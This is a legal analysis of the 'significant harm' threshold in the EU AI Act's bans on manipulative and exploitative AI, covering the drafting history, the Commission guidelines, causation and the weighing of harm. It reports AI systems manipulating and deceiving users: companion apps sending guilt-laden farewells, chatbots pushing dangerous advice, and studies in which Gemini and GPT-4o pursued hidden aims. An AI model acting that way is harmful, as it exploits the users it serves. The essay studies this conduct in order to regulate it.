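# The significant harm threshold in the EU AI Act's bans on manipulative AI

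## What the two bans say and where the harm condition came from

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to risk. Most systems face few or no obligations, some must meet detailed requirements, and Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright. The list originally had eight entries, and the EU's legislators added two more in 2026. The first two entries on the list concern influence over human behaviour. Article 5(1)(a), the manipulation ban, covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b), the exploitation ban, covers AI systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their particular social or economic circumstances.

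Both bans apply only where the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to cause it. An AI system can therefore deceive people and change their decisions but still fall outside Article 5 because the harm is too small. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, acknowledges this in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) (the guidelines), which include a section on manipulative, deceptive and exploitative systems that escape the bans because significant harm is unlikely. The Act does not define significant harm, even though the reach of both bans depends on it.

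### The four conditions

The manipulation ban concerns AI systems that work through "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or through techniques that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". In paragraphs 60 and 61 of the guidelines, the Commission breaks the provision down into four conditions:

1. Someone places the AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
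2. The system deploys at least one of the three kinds of technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The distorted behaviour "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm to that person, to another person or to a group.

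All four must hold at once, and a plausible causal link must run from the technique through the distorted behaviour to the harm.

The exploitation ban has the same structure (paragraphs 98 and 99), with two substantive differences. The system "exploits any of the vulnerabilities" of a person or a specific group, rather than deploying a technique. And the distortion need not appreciably impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision because, the Commission explains, the vulnerabilities already reduce that ability. A smaller difference is that Article 5(1)(b) lists only "that person or another person" as possible victims, although the Commission includes groups in its list of conditions.

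The Act does not define the three techniques, but the European Commission explains them. Subliminal techniques use stimuli that a person does not consciously notice, such as images that flash by too quickly in a video or a voice too quiet to register. EU law already bars them from audiovisual advertising. Purposefully manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation. The Commission's examples include background audio that makes users anxious and messages tailored to an individual's personal data. The person may well notice the attempt and still be unable to resist it. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam.

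The Commission does not read "purposefully" as requiring that a human intended the manipulation, since a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from reinforcement learning on human feedback, a training method that rewards the answers people rate highly. Merely incidental manipulation falls outside the ban, but only if the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. Similarly, the Commission says a chatbot's ordinary factual errors may not count as deception if the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards, and if the system is not meant for sensitive fields such as health, education or elections.

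The exploitation ban protects people only if they are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Age covers everyone under 18 as well as older people, who may have reduced cognitive capacities or struggle with complex technology. Disability means a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment that, together with other barriers, hinders full participation in society. A specific social or economic situation may be extreme poverty or membership of an ethnic or religious minority, and the Commission extends the category to temporary circumstances such as unemployment, over-indebtedness or migration status. Loneliness does not qualify, because anyone may experience it. If a companion chatbot exploits the loneliness of an adult who is not vulnerable in any of these three ways, only the manipulation ban could apply, and that ban has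 an additional requirement about informed decisions.

The four conditions are formally separate, but the Commission's guidelines also bring harm into conditions other than the harm condition. Whether manipulative behaviour counts as purposeful can depend on what the provider did about likely significant harm, and the Commission defines exploitation as a harmful use of a vulnerability.

### Recital 29 and the kinds of harm

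Article 5 uses the words "significant harm" without specifying what kind of harm. The physical, psychological and financial harms that commentators usually list come from recital 29. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals don't set rules themselves. In the European Commission's online edition, *Recital 29*, significant harms are "in particular" those with "sufficiently important adverse impacts on physical, psychological health or financial interests".

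The phrase "in particular" leaves the list open, and in its guidelines the Commission adds economic harm, such as financial exclusion. It also accepts that broader societal harm may compound the harm to individuals. "Sufficiently important" is little help as a definition because it replaces one word for seriousness with another.

Several other points that are easy to mistake for part of the bans also appear only in recital 29. Harm may accumulate over time, and the provider or deployer need not intend to cause it. The bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy with the patient's explicit consent. Common commercial practices that comply with the law, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

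### How the condition changed in the drafts

Both bans have included some harm condition from the beginning. When the Commission presented its proposal in April 2021, Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager described the target as systems that use subliminal techniques to cause physical or psychological harm. Her example, reported in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable ‘subliminal’ AI systems* (2021), was a toy with a voice assistant that manipulates a child into doing something dangerous.

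The Council of the European Union, which represents the governments of the member states, then set out its revisions in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The directly elected European Parliament voted on its amendments on 14 June 2023, and its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) prints them beside the Commission's original wording. The four versions of the manipulation ban compare as follows.

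| Version | Techniques | Distortion of behaviour | Harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Subliminal | "In order to" distort | Physical or psychological | Likely |
| Council, late 2022 | Subliminal | Objective or effect | Physical or psychological | Reasonably likely |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Objective or effect, with appreciable impairment | Significant | Likely |
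| Final Act, June 2024 | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Objective or effect, with appreciable impairment | Significant | Reasonably likely |

Parliament changed the condition from physical or psychological harm to significant harm. This extended the ban to financial loss but removed minor physical and psychological harm from it. Under the 2021 wording, a chatbot that tricked a pensioner out of their savings would have fallen outside the ban unless the loss also damaged somebody's health. The 2021 proposal also set no minimum severity, so on its face a slight injury or a brief spell of distress would have been enough.

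The phrase "reasonably likely" came from the Council, whose 2022 text added it but still covered only physical or psychological harm. Parliament kept the Commission's wording, "likely". The final Act combines Parliament's standard of harm with the Council's standard of probability.

The effect of adding "reasonably" is harder to tell. In ordinary English, "reasonably likely" may set a slightly lower bar than "likely". But the European Commission connects the phrase with what a provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen, so a company could argue that the harm was not foreseeable, which would not be a defence under a test of probability alone. In EU consumer law, "likely" is already a low bar, since the Commission equates it with "capable". Compared with that usage, the final wording probably narrows the bans slightly.

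Most of the other changes widened the bans. The phrase "in order to" in the 2021 proposal suggests that somebody must have intended the distortion, but under the Council's version a distorting effect was enough. Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques to subliminal ones, and groups to the possible victims. The Council extended the exploitation ban to people whose social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. Parliament also added a narrowing requirement, that the technique appreciably impair an informed decision. It wanted an express exception for approved therapy with specific informed consent too, but only the sentence on medical treatment in recital 29 remains of it.

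This seems to have caused little division in the European Parliament, which passed the amendments as a whole by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* procedure file.

### Addressees, fines and dates

Both bans bind providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission does not regard criminal activity as purely personal, so a fraudster cannot rely on the exception for private use. The Act also applies to companies outside the Union if they place a system on the EU market or if people in the Union use its output. Open-source systems are not exempt from Article 5. The Act does not cover research and testing before a system reaches the market, or systems exclusively for military,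 defence or national security purposes.

The bans also apply to general-purpose systems such as chatbots. The Commission expects their providers to build in proportionate safeguards against foreseeable manipulation, and expects deployers not to bypass them.

The fine for a breach can reach EUR 35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover in the preceding year, whichever is higher. The Act sets no higher fine. The Commission concludes from this, in paragraph 57 of the guidelines, that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly. "Significant harm" is an open term, and a narrow interpretation favours the company when it is unclear whether a harm qualifies.

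The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but accounts differ on when authorities could first enforce them. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, gives the date as 2 August 2025 in its analysis *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, while the European Commission gives it as 2 August 2026 in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026).

Both dates have a basis in the Act, whose chapters start to apply in stages. The penalty provisions started to apply on 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to designate their market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce the Act. The chapter containing those authorities' powers and procedures, and individuals' right to complain to them, started to apply a year later. During that year, the Act provided for fines, but most of the powers and procedures for imposing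 them did not yet apply. In May 2026, nine months after the deadline, the Commission reported that member states were still designating authorities. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action.

### The status of the guidelines

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the prohibitions, but they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission stresses that its examples are indicative and that each case must be assessed individually. National authorities still have reason to follow the guidelines, because in cross-border cases a Union procedure can end with the Commission deciding whether a system breaches Article 5.

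The Commission published the draft guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply, but had approved only their content. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025) postponed formal adoption, and with it the guidelines' application, until all language versions were ready. The Commission adopted the guidelines in July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento. They have been available in all official EU languages since 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, an overview by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

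For the two bans, BioDiritto's summary of the July text contains the same elements as the February version: a technique or a vulnerability, material distortion, and significant harm that has occurred or is reasonably likely. The Bundesnetzagentur's overview calls for more caution because, under the exploitation ban, it repeats the manipulation ban's condition that the system deploy subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, which Article 5(1)(b) does not require.

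## How the technique must lead to the harm

Under both bans, the technique or the exploitation of a vulnerability must distort someone's behaviour, and that behaviour must then cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. The European Commission discusses this causal chain separately from its four conditions, so the Future of Privacy Forum counts it as a fifth.

Under this wording, both bans cover harm only if someone's distorted behaviour causes it. Suppose a chatbot insults a user until the user becomes ill with anxiety. The illness may be serious, but distorted behaviour did not cause it unless the insults changed what the user did or decided. The Commission does not apply this requirement strictly. One of its examples of harm is AI-driven harassment that leads to distress and insomnia, without any decision by the victim.

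### Material distortion

The manipulation ban ties material distortion to an appreciable impairment of people's ability to make an informed decision. In paragraphs 76 to 78 of its guidelines, the European Commission says the impact must be substantial and undermine the person's autonomy and free choice. An impairment is appreciable if it substantially reduces people's ability to make informed and autonomous decisions, including when they form opinions and beliefs.

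The ban does not apply to a technique merely because it changes someone's decision. A chatbot that convinces a smoker to quit by presenting accurate statistics leaves the smoker better informed and is engaging in lawful persuasion.

According to paragraph 79, an informed decision requires a person to understand the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect their own behaviour. Few people who use a chatbot know how it may be influencing them, so the last requirement, taken literally, would make most decisions reached with a chatbot's help poorly informed from the start. The ban must then depend on how much less informed the technique made the decision.

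The Future of Privacy Forum objects that the conditions contain "highly subjective elements", and singles out influence on how people form values and opinions. This is a fair criticism of the guidelines, but the Act limits the problem. Article 5 covers a changed opinion only if it leads to behaviour that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Authorities can also use a benchmark from consumer law instead of having to work out what each user was thinking.

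### The average person and the specific individual

The wording of the manipulation ban closely follows the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which defines material distortion in nearly the same terms but only for consumers' transactional decisions, such as whether to buy a product. The European Commission treats the directive as a source of inspiration and draws on three judgments of the Court of Justice. Among them is *Canal Digital Danmark* (2016), which it cites for the rule that an authority need only prove that a practice is capable of changing people's behaviour, not that it did. It also cites *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) for the point that even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the decision.

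The third judgment, *Compass Banca* (2024), probably matters most for AI. The test in consumer law is a practice's effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In *Compass Banca* the Court accepted that constraints such as cognitive biases may impair even this person's decisions. Manipulative techniques typically exploit such biases, so a company cannot defend one simply by saying that a sensible user would have seen through it.

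An authority applying the average-consumer test can use its own judgement together with behavioural research, and does not have to show that a given percentage of people would have fallen for the practice. The AI Act's equivalent of the average consumer is the average individual in the group that the system targets. Under paragraph 81, an authority can instead examine the effect on a specific individual if the average perspective is difficult to apply or ineffective, for example because the manipulation is highly personalised.

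For chatbots, this exception could easily become the usual approach. A chatbot composes each reply for one user, so an authority may have no common message whose effect on an average person it could assess. The individual perspective avoids that problem, but evidence that a system impaired one person's judgement does not establish much about the system as the provider supplies it to everyone else.

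### Why the exploitation ban omits informed decisions

The exploitation ban does not require that a person's ability to make informed decisions be impaired, because vulnerable people already have a reduced capacity to make them. The European Commission adds in paragraph 113 that vulnerable people cannot protect themselves as other adults might.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is easier to apply because it doesn't require proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. One of the Commission's examples is an AI toy that gives children digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. The child may understand both the challenge and the reward. An authority would only have to show that the toy exploited the child's age, substantially changed the child's behaviour and made a serious injury reasonably likely.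 If an adult accepted the same challenges, the authority would also have to show that the rewards impaired the adult's ability to make an informed decision.

In its guidelines, the Commission says authorities should interpret material distortion the same way under both bans, but its general definition of the term includes impairing people's ability to make informed decisions. Authorities have to leave that part out when they apply the exploitation ban.

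### Objective or effect

Both bans cover systems that have either "the objective" or "the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. The objective may belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself, since under the Act AI systems can pursue implicit objectives that nobody programmed. This objective differs from the system's intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions and marketing. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that flashes brief visual cues to influence purchases, an objective that is evident from its design whatever the provider's documents say.

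If the system has a distorting effect, the intentions of the provider and deployer do not matter. The effect need not have occurred, but an authority needs sufficient indication that the effect is likely, based on the circumstances, existing scientific knowledge and information about how the system influences people in real life.

If the manipulation ban required somebody to intend the distortion, the words "or the effect" would have almost no function, and the Commission expressly includes systems that learn manipulation without any human intending it. Some commentators nevertheless read a requirement of intent into the ban because of the word "purposefully". *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes the ban as covering only intentional manipulation. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) makes the related criticism that "purposefully" imports *mens rea*, the guilty mind of criminal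 law, into a statistical process.

Under Recital 29, the provider or deployer need not intend to cause significant harm. This does not settle whether they must intend to distort behaviour, since a seller may deliberately manipulate customers without wishing them harm. The main argument against requiring such intent is therefore the wording of Article 5 itself.

This wording also addresses an early objection. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, pointed out that few vendors would admit to an intention to manipulate, and that they could sell general-purpose systems for their customers to reconfigure. This was a serious gap because the draft covered only systems used "in order to" distort behaviour. Under the final Act, a vendor gains little by denying that intention if its system has the effect of distorting behaviour.

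### A plausible link and a reasonable likelihood

The European Commission describes the required causal link as "plausible/reasonably likely", so it treats causation and probability largely as one question. An authority can act before anyone has suffered harm. Under paragraph 94, it is particularly relevant whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether they took appropriate measures to prevent or mitigate it. The standard is objective and relies on accepted technical and scientific criteria, so a provider cannot excuse itself by saying it never thought about the risk.

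The Commission adds that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, but does not say in which direction. Opacity makes a causal link harder to show, which would favour the company unless authorities hold the opacity against it.

In paragraph 95, the Commission encourages companies to be transparent about what the system can do and give users suitable controls, to comply with other relevant laws, and to follow professional and industry standards for safe AI. The Commission accepts compliance with other laws as an indication that the company has mitigated the risk, though compliance does not guarantee that the system is lawful under Article 5.

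Harm does not count if it results from factors external to the system that the provider or deployer could neither control nor reasonably foresee. Under an earlier version of this exclusion, a recital in the 2021 draft, intention could not be presumed where the distortion resulted from external factors outside the provider's or user's control. This worried Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who concluded that the draft left out harm arising from the dynamics among a system's users, such as discriminatory ratings on dating apps and online markets.

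The exclusion in the final recital 29 is narrower because it describes the external factors as ones that may not be reasonably foreseeable. Providers of rating systems can foresee that some users will be prejudiced, so they could hardly rely on it. This answers the objection about causation, but most of these harms would still fall outside the bans. An authority would have to find a manipulative technique or an exploited vulnerability, and biased ratings from other users are usually neither.

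### The well-being chatbot

In paragraph 84, the European Commission applies the test to a provider's chatbot for healthy living. The chatbot exploits individual vulnerabilities and pushes some users into dangerous activities, such as excessive exercise without rest or water. One can reasonably expect some users to follow this advice, when they would not otherwise have done these things, and to suffer a heart attack or another serious health problem. The manipulation ban applies even if the provider intended none of this. According to the Commission, it is enough that the chatbot can distort behaviour in this harmful way and that the provider has not taken appropriate measures to prevent it.

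Now suppose the provider does take such measures. It tests the chatbot with simulated users, limits how much exercise it can recommend, has it ask about heart conditions and monitors conversations for dangerous advice. If these safeguards work, significant harm is no longer reasonably likely and the chatbot is outside the ban. Given these precautions, a rare piece of bad advice would probably count as incidental manipulation, which the ban does not cover.

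In a third version, a user of the chatbot becomes depressed after a bereavement, stops eating and falls seriously ill. The provider would not be responsible for this harm under Article 5. The Commission explains external factors with a similar example, in which a provider may be unable to foresee depression caused by events in a person's life that the provider does not know about and that occur outside the person's interactions with the system.

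The answer changes if the user tells the chatbot about the depression and the chatbot uses it to press for more extreme dieting. The depression still has an outside cause, but the chatbot exploits it, and a provider of a well-being service can foresee that some users will be depressed. The exclusion should therefore cover only harm from outside events, not harm that a system causes by exploiting a condition with outside causes.

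### A ban on effects or a test of diligence

Article 5 does not mention foreseeability or safeguards. Yet in the European Commission's analysis of the well-being chatbot, whether the ban applies depends partly on what the provider did. This could turn a ban on certain effects into a test of the provider's diligence.

The two readings lead to different results when precautions fail. Suppose the provider of the well-being chatbot installs every safeguard an expert would recommend, but the chatbot still pushes some users into dangerous exercise and one of them has a heart attack. If Article 5 bans effects, the chatbot is prohibited because it has caused significant harm. Under the guidelines, the provider could argue that it took appropriate measures and that the harm was not reasonably foreseeable.

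There is a good case for the diligence reading. The bans apply from the moment a provider places a system on the market, so the provider can comply only if it can tell in advance whether its system is lawful. The word "reasonably" also suggests a standard based on what a careful company could expect. Finally, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will probably influence somebody in a seriously harmful way despite every precaution, so a strict ban on effects could make nearly all general-purpose chatbots unlawful and subject to the Act's highest fines.

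But the text gives this reading only limited support. "Reasonably" qualifies "likely", not "causes", so it has no obvious role once the harm has occurred. The sentence on external factors in recital 29 is about whether one can assume an intention to distort behaviour. The Commission applies it to the causal link, although neither ban requires intention. The Act also already takes diligence into account in setting fines. Under Article 99, authorities consider a company's precautions and whether it acted intentionally or negligently. They could therefore find that a careful provider has breached Article 5 and still impose a small fine or none.

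It seems best to treat safeguards as evidence of how likely the harm is, rather than as an excuse. This gives the same result as the Commission's approach in most cases, because good safeguards usually make harm unlikely. The results differ only for providers whose safeguards look appropriate but do not work. Even on the diligence reading, those providers would be protected only until the first reports of injuries. After that, the harm is foreseeable, and a provider that leaves the chatbot unchanged is no longer diligent.

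### Proving the chain

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that significant harm from chatbots will be difficult to prove. He gives the example of a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. The chatbot reportedly reinforced his despair about the environment and told him that they would live together in heaven. His widow believes that he would still be alive without these conversations. But he was already in psychological distress, so Krook considers it difficult to attribute his death to the chatbot alone. His death also did not serve the company's aim of keeping users engaged.

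Krook relies on a recital from the European Parliament's draft. The guidelines remove some of these obstacles. An authority needs a plausible causal link, but the chatbot does not have to be the only cause. The company's commercial aim is irrelevant if the system had a distorting effect. Evidence is still a problem, because the authority would need the conversations and some reason to believe that the man would otherwise have acted differently.

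Controlled experiments can help with that second question because they compare people who talked to a manipulative chatbot with people who did not. In one such experiment, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They randomly assigned participants to read one-sided information cards, to talk to a model that had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive, or to talk to a model explicitly instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency.

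In the finance experiments, participants divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to invest a real bonus of about one dollar in their chosen strategy. Participants who talked to either model were significantly more likely to reverse their initial preference and to invest the bonus than those who read the cards. The effects were weaker for public policy and weakest for health.

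These results show that a chatbot can change decisions, but they are weaker evidence that manipulation caused the change. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the explicitly manipulative model's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% for the model with only a hidden goal. Yet in finance, the two models did not differ significantly in how many people reversed their preference or invested the bonus. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped participants engage with the technical details, which would have informed their decisions rather than impaired them.

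A smaller trial comes closer to showing material distortion because its control group also talked to a chatbot. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people choose between one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product above the stated budget or a subscription with hidden costs. When OpenAI's GPT-4o had a hidden aim, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of financial cases, against 28.3% with a neutral version (the paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%). In emotional dilemmas, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Most participants found the manipulative chatbot helpful, which suggests that they did not recognise the influence. But the choices were hypothetical, so nobody lost money.

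Both experiments used models that researchers had instructed to influence people. An authority needs evidence about actual products to meet the first condition, that a company supplies or uses such a system. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps and found that 37% received manipulative replies, such as appeals to guilt. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and worked through curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. This is good evidence of a technique and its effect on behaviour, but staying in a conversation longer is not in itself significant harm.

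No ethical experiment can demonstrate the last causal step, the significant harm itself, because researchers may not deliberately cause it, as Akbulut and colleagues note in their discussion of Article 5. An authority would have to combine experiments with complaints, medical evidence and records of how people used the system. The provider holds much of this information.

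## When harm is significant and whose harm counts

Even if an authority proves that a manipulative chatbot harmed someone, neither ban applies unless the harm is significant. The European Commission treats significance as depending on the facts of each case, so its guidelines set no minimum financial loss or severity of injury. They describe the kinds of harm that count, list five considerations for judging how serious a harm is, and give examples of harms that are significant and harms that are not.

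### The kinds of harm

Physical harm means death, injury or damage to health, and the European Commission also includes damage to property. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that encourages users to harm themselves or attack other people. Psychological harm affects mental health and emotional well-being. It is harder to measure, partly because it may build up for a long time before anyone notices. Financial and economic harm includes lost money, exclusion from financial services and economic instability. For this type, the Commission gives the example of a chatbot whose fraudulent products "cause significant financial harms", without specifying how much customers must lose.

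One harm often leads to another. Addictive design can cause anxiety and depression, which in turn cause insomnia and physical illness. A deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person, may distress its victim and harm other people of the same gender or ethnic origin. The Commission therefore wants authorities to consider such harms in combination (paragraph 90). Suppose a woman loses EUR 800 to a chatbot's scam, sleeps badly for two months and withdraws from her friends. Each effect might be too small on its own, but together they could be significant.

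### The five considerations

Paragraph 92 lists what authorities could take into account:

- Severity is the degree of harm, judged by objective and observable effects.
- Context and cumulative effects include the existing state of affairs and the combined result of several actions.
- Scale and intensity concern how many people the system harms and how strongly.
- Vulnerability matters because a harm that most adults could bear may be unacceptable for a child, an older person or a person with a disability.
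- Duration and reversibility matter because lasting or irreversible harm typically meets the threshold. Brief, reversible effects may count for less unless they occur often.

Only the last of these comes close to a rule. The European Commission does not rank the considerations or explain what to do when they conflict. They also overlap. A user's existing debt, for example, is part of the context but may also make the user vulnerable, so an authority could easily count it twice.

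### Two judgments on nature conservation

The Commission derives the five considerations by analogy from other EU laws that, it says, use the concept of significant harm. It cites two judgments, but neither interprets that phrase. Both concern Article 6(3) of the Habitats Directive. Under that article, if a project is likely to have a "significant effect" on a protected natural site, the authorities must assess the project's implications for the site. They may then approve it only if they are certain that it will not adversely affect the site's integrity.

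In the European Court of Justice's *Case C-127/02* (2004), known as *Waddenvereniging*, two Dutch conservation associations challenged licences for mechanical cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea. They argued that the fishing damaged the seabed and took food from oystercatchers and eider ducks. The Court held that an effect is significant if it is likely to undermine the site's conservation objectives, judged in light of the conditions at that site. Authorities must also consider the project's effects in combination with those of other projects. If objective information does not rule out a significant effect, they must assess the project. They must refuse permission if reasonable scientific doubt about the site's integrity remains after the assessment.

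The European Court of Justice's *Case C-258/11* (2013), known as *Sweetman*, concerned a bypass around the Irish city of Galway. The road would have permanently destroyed 1.47 hectares, or about half of one per cent, of a protected site's 270 hectares of limestone pavement, a rare and irreplaceable habitat. The Irish planning board accepted that the local impact was severe but thought that the site as a whole would keep its integrity. The Court held that the lasting and irreparable loss of even part of such a habitat adversely affects a site's integrity if the site was protected to conserve that habitat. The Court followed the approach of its adviser, the Advocate General. UK Human Rights Blog's *Habitats* (2012) reports that her key question was "why was this site designated and what are its conservation objectives?"

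### Whether the analogy carries over to people

Part of the analogy is useful. Both judgments measure an effect against what the law protects rather than against a fixed quantity. For people, that means their health and financial interests, so losing EUR 500 may be trivial for one user but significant for another who can then no longer pay the rent. *Sweetman* also supports the view that permanent harm can be significant even if it affects a tiny part of the whole. If a fitness chatbot causes lasting heart damage in a few of its million users, the provider cannot defend itself by arguing that the rest were unharmed.

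The main difference is that a likely significant effect in *Waddenvereniging* leads only to an assessment, whereas significant harm under the AI Act is the final condition of a ban that carries the law's highest fines. A low threshold is easier to justify when meeting it only requires a developer to carry out a study. Another difference is that conservation authorities must refuse a project if they are unsure that it is safe, whereas authorities applying Article 5 must show that harm is at least reasonably likely. A damaging project, such as a road, can also still go ahead for imperative reasons of overriding public interest, but the two bans on manipulation and exploitation have no such exception.

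A protected site also has conservation objectives, but nobody has drawn up an equivalent for people. The European Commission describes the purpose of the bans as protecting individual autonomy and well-being. If autonomy were the standard for judging harm, however, every material distortion of behaviour would be significant harm, and the harm condition would add nothing.

In paragraph 93, the Commission again relies on environmental law, citing Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to argue that authorities should consider systemic and indirect effects as well as immediate ones. Article 114 of the same treaty would have been a more natural source, because it is the main legal basis of the AI Act and also refers to a high level of protection for health, safety and consumers.

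Conservation practice also offers no scale that authorities could adopt. According to a document published by Natural England, the public adviser on nature conservation in England, there is no definitive explanation of how large an effect must be to count as significant. The judgments are best read as support for considering context, accumulation and permanence, but they are poor evidence of how high the threshold in Article 5 should be.

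### Injuries and bruises

In paragraph 93, the European Commission counts deaths, injuries, serious effects on health and the destruction of property as significant physical harms. It treats bruises and temporary discomfort as minor, but says authorities should still check whether the victims are children, how many people are affected and whether there are other harms.

Minor injuries can also be evidence of a greater danger. Suppose an AI toy encourages children to climb bookcases, and the first twenty children who fall are only bruised. A fall from that height could fracture a skull. Since the bans cover practices that are reasonably likely to cause significant harm, the authority should consider the injuries that later falls may cause.

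### Two companion apps

The European Commission gives two examples of companion apps that imitate human emotions to appeal to their users. In paragraph 88, the app makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour or harm to other people. These effects can be significant harm. In paragraph 134, the app merely makes users more engaged. It stays outside the bans as long as it does not otherwise manipulate or deceive them in a way that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or "unhealthy attachment and dependency".

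These examples leave it unclear whether dependence is itself a significant harm. In the first, dependence leads to harms such as suicidal behaviour. In the second, the Commission lists it alongside serious psychological and physical harm. The answer matters for a user who spends five hours a day with an AI companion and feels miserable without it, but is in no danger of suicide.

Severe dependence should probably count as significant harm, because it can last for years and is hard to reverse. Time spent in the app would be weak evidence of dependence, since people also spend hours on hobbies they enjoy. Stronger evidence would be that users had tried to stop and failed, or had neglected their sleep, work or friends. The manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps keep people talking for longer, but an authority would need evidence of failed attempts to stop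 or of neglect to show significant harm.

### The quit-smoking chatbot

Another of the European Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. Users may experience physical discomfort and stress, but the Commission considers significant harm unlikely because these effects are temporary, unavoidable and outweighed by the long-term health benefits.

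None of the five considerations mentions benefits. If authorities could freely subtract benefits from harm, the provider of a manipulative gambling app might argue that the pleasure of most players outweighs the losses of a few. The Commission did not need to weigh benefits in the chatbot's case, since mild and temporary withdrawal symptoms fall below the threshold anyway. Where authorities do weigh benefits, they should count only those that go to the person harmed and could not be obtained without the harm. The chatbot passes this test for most smokers, but it might fail for a user with a history of severe depression who becomes suicidal because of withdrawal.

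### Many small losses or a few large ones

Suppose one chatbot deceives 200,000 people into paying EUR 15 each for a worthless horoscope, while another persuades 50 pensioners to put EUR 20,000 each into a sham investment. The first causes a total loss of EUR 3 million and the second EUR 1 million.

Paragraph 92 treats harm to a large number of people as relevant, which counts against the first chatbot. But paragraph 91 says the individual effects should always be "material and significant", and few people suffer much from losing EUR 15. Read literally, paragraph 91 leaves the first chatbot outside the ban even though it causes three times the loss. Two variations show where scale could still matter.

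| People affected | Loss per person | Total loss | Is the harm significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | EUR 15, once | EUR 3 million | Probably not |
| 200,000 | EUR 15 a month for five years (EUR 900) | EUR 180 million | Possibly, especially for people on low incomes |
| 5,000 | EUR 600 | EUR 3 million | Borderline, so scale could decide |
| 50 | EUR 20,000 | EUR 1 million | Almost certainly |

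The simplest way to reconcile the two paragraphs is to treat significant harm to individuals as a minimum and use scale to decide borderline cases. Scale also makes it more likely that at least one person suffers significant harm. If an unexpected charge of EUR 15 pushes one customer in a thousand into an unauthorised overdraft with heavy fees, the first chatbot does this to 200 people, some of whom may suffer significant harm even though the average customer does not.

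The text provides a good argument against any such minimum. The manipulation ban covers significant harm to a "group of persons" as well as to a person. If at least one member always had to suffer significant harm individually, the reference to groups would add very little, because the ban would already cover that member. On this view, a loss of EUR 3 million to a group of customers could be significant even if each customer lost very little. Authorities will probably still follow paragraph 91, since the European Commission wants them to interpret the bans narrowly and consumer law already covers small losses, but the Court of Justice would be free to disagree.

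### Harm that accumulates

Small harms to a single person may also add up over time. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in 2021 that such harm is difficult to prove because it can accumulate without any single event crossing a threshold of seriousness. They had in mind highly personalised services and companies that measure success by how long users stay. They compared the draft Act unfavourably with the law on intimate partner violence, which increasingly considers the pattern of a relationship and not just separate assaults.

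The final Act partly addresses this objection. Under recital 29, significant harm includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". The guidelines repeat the point for psychological harm and include cumulative effects among the five considerations. Under paragraph 84, the harm can also take any length of time to appear, as with addiction-like behaviour, as long as it is reasonably likely.

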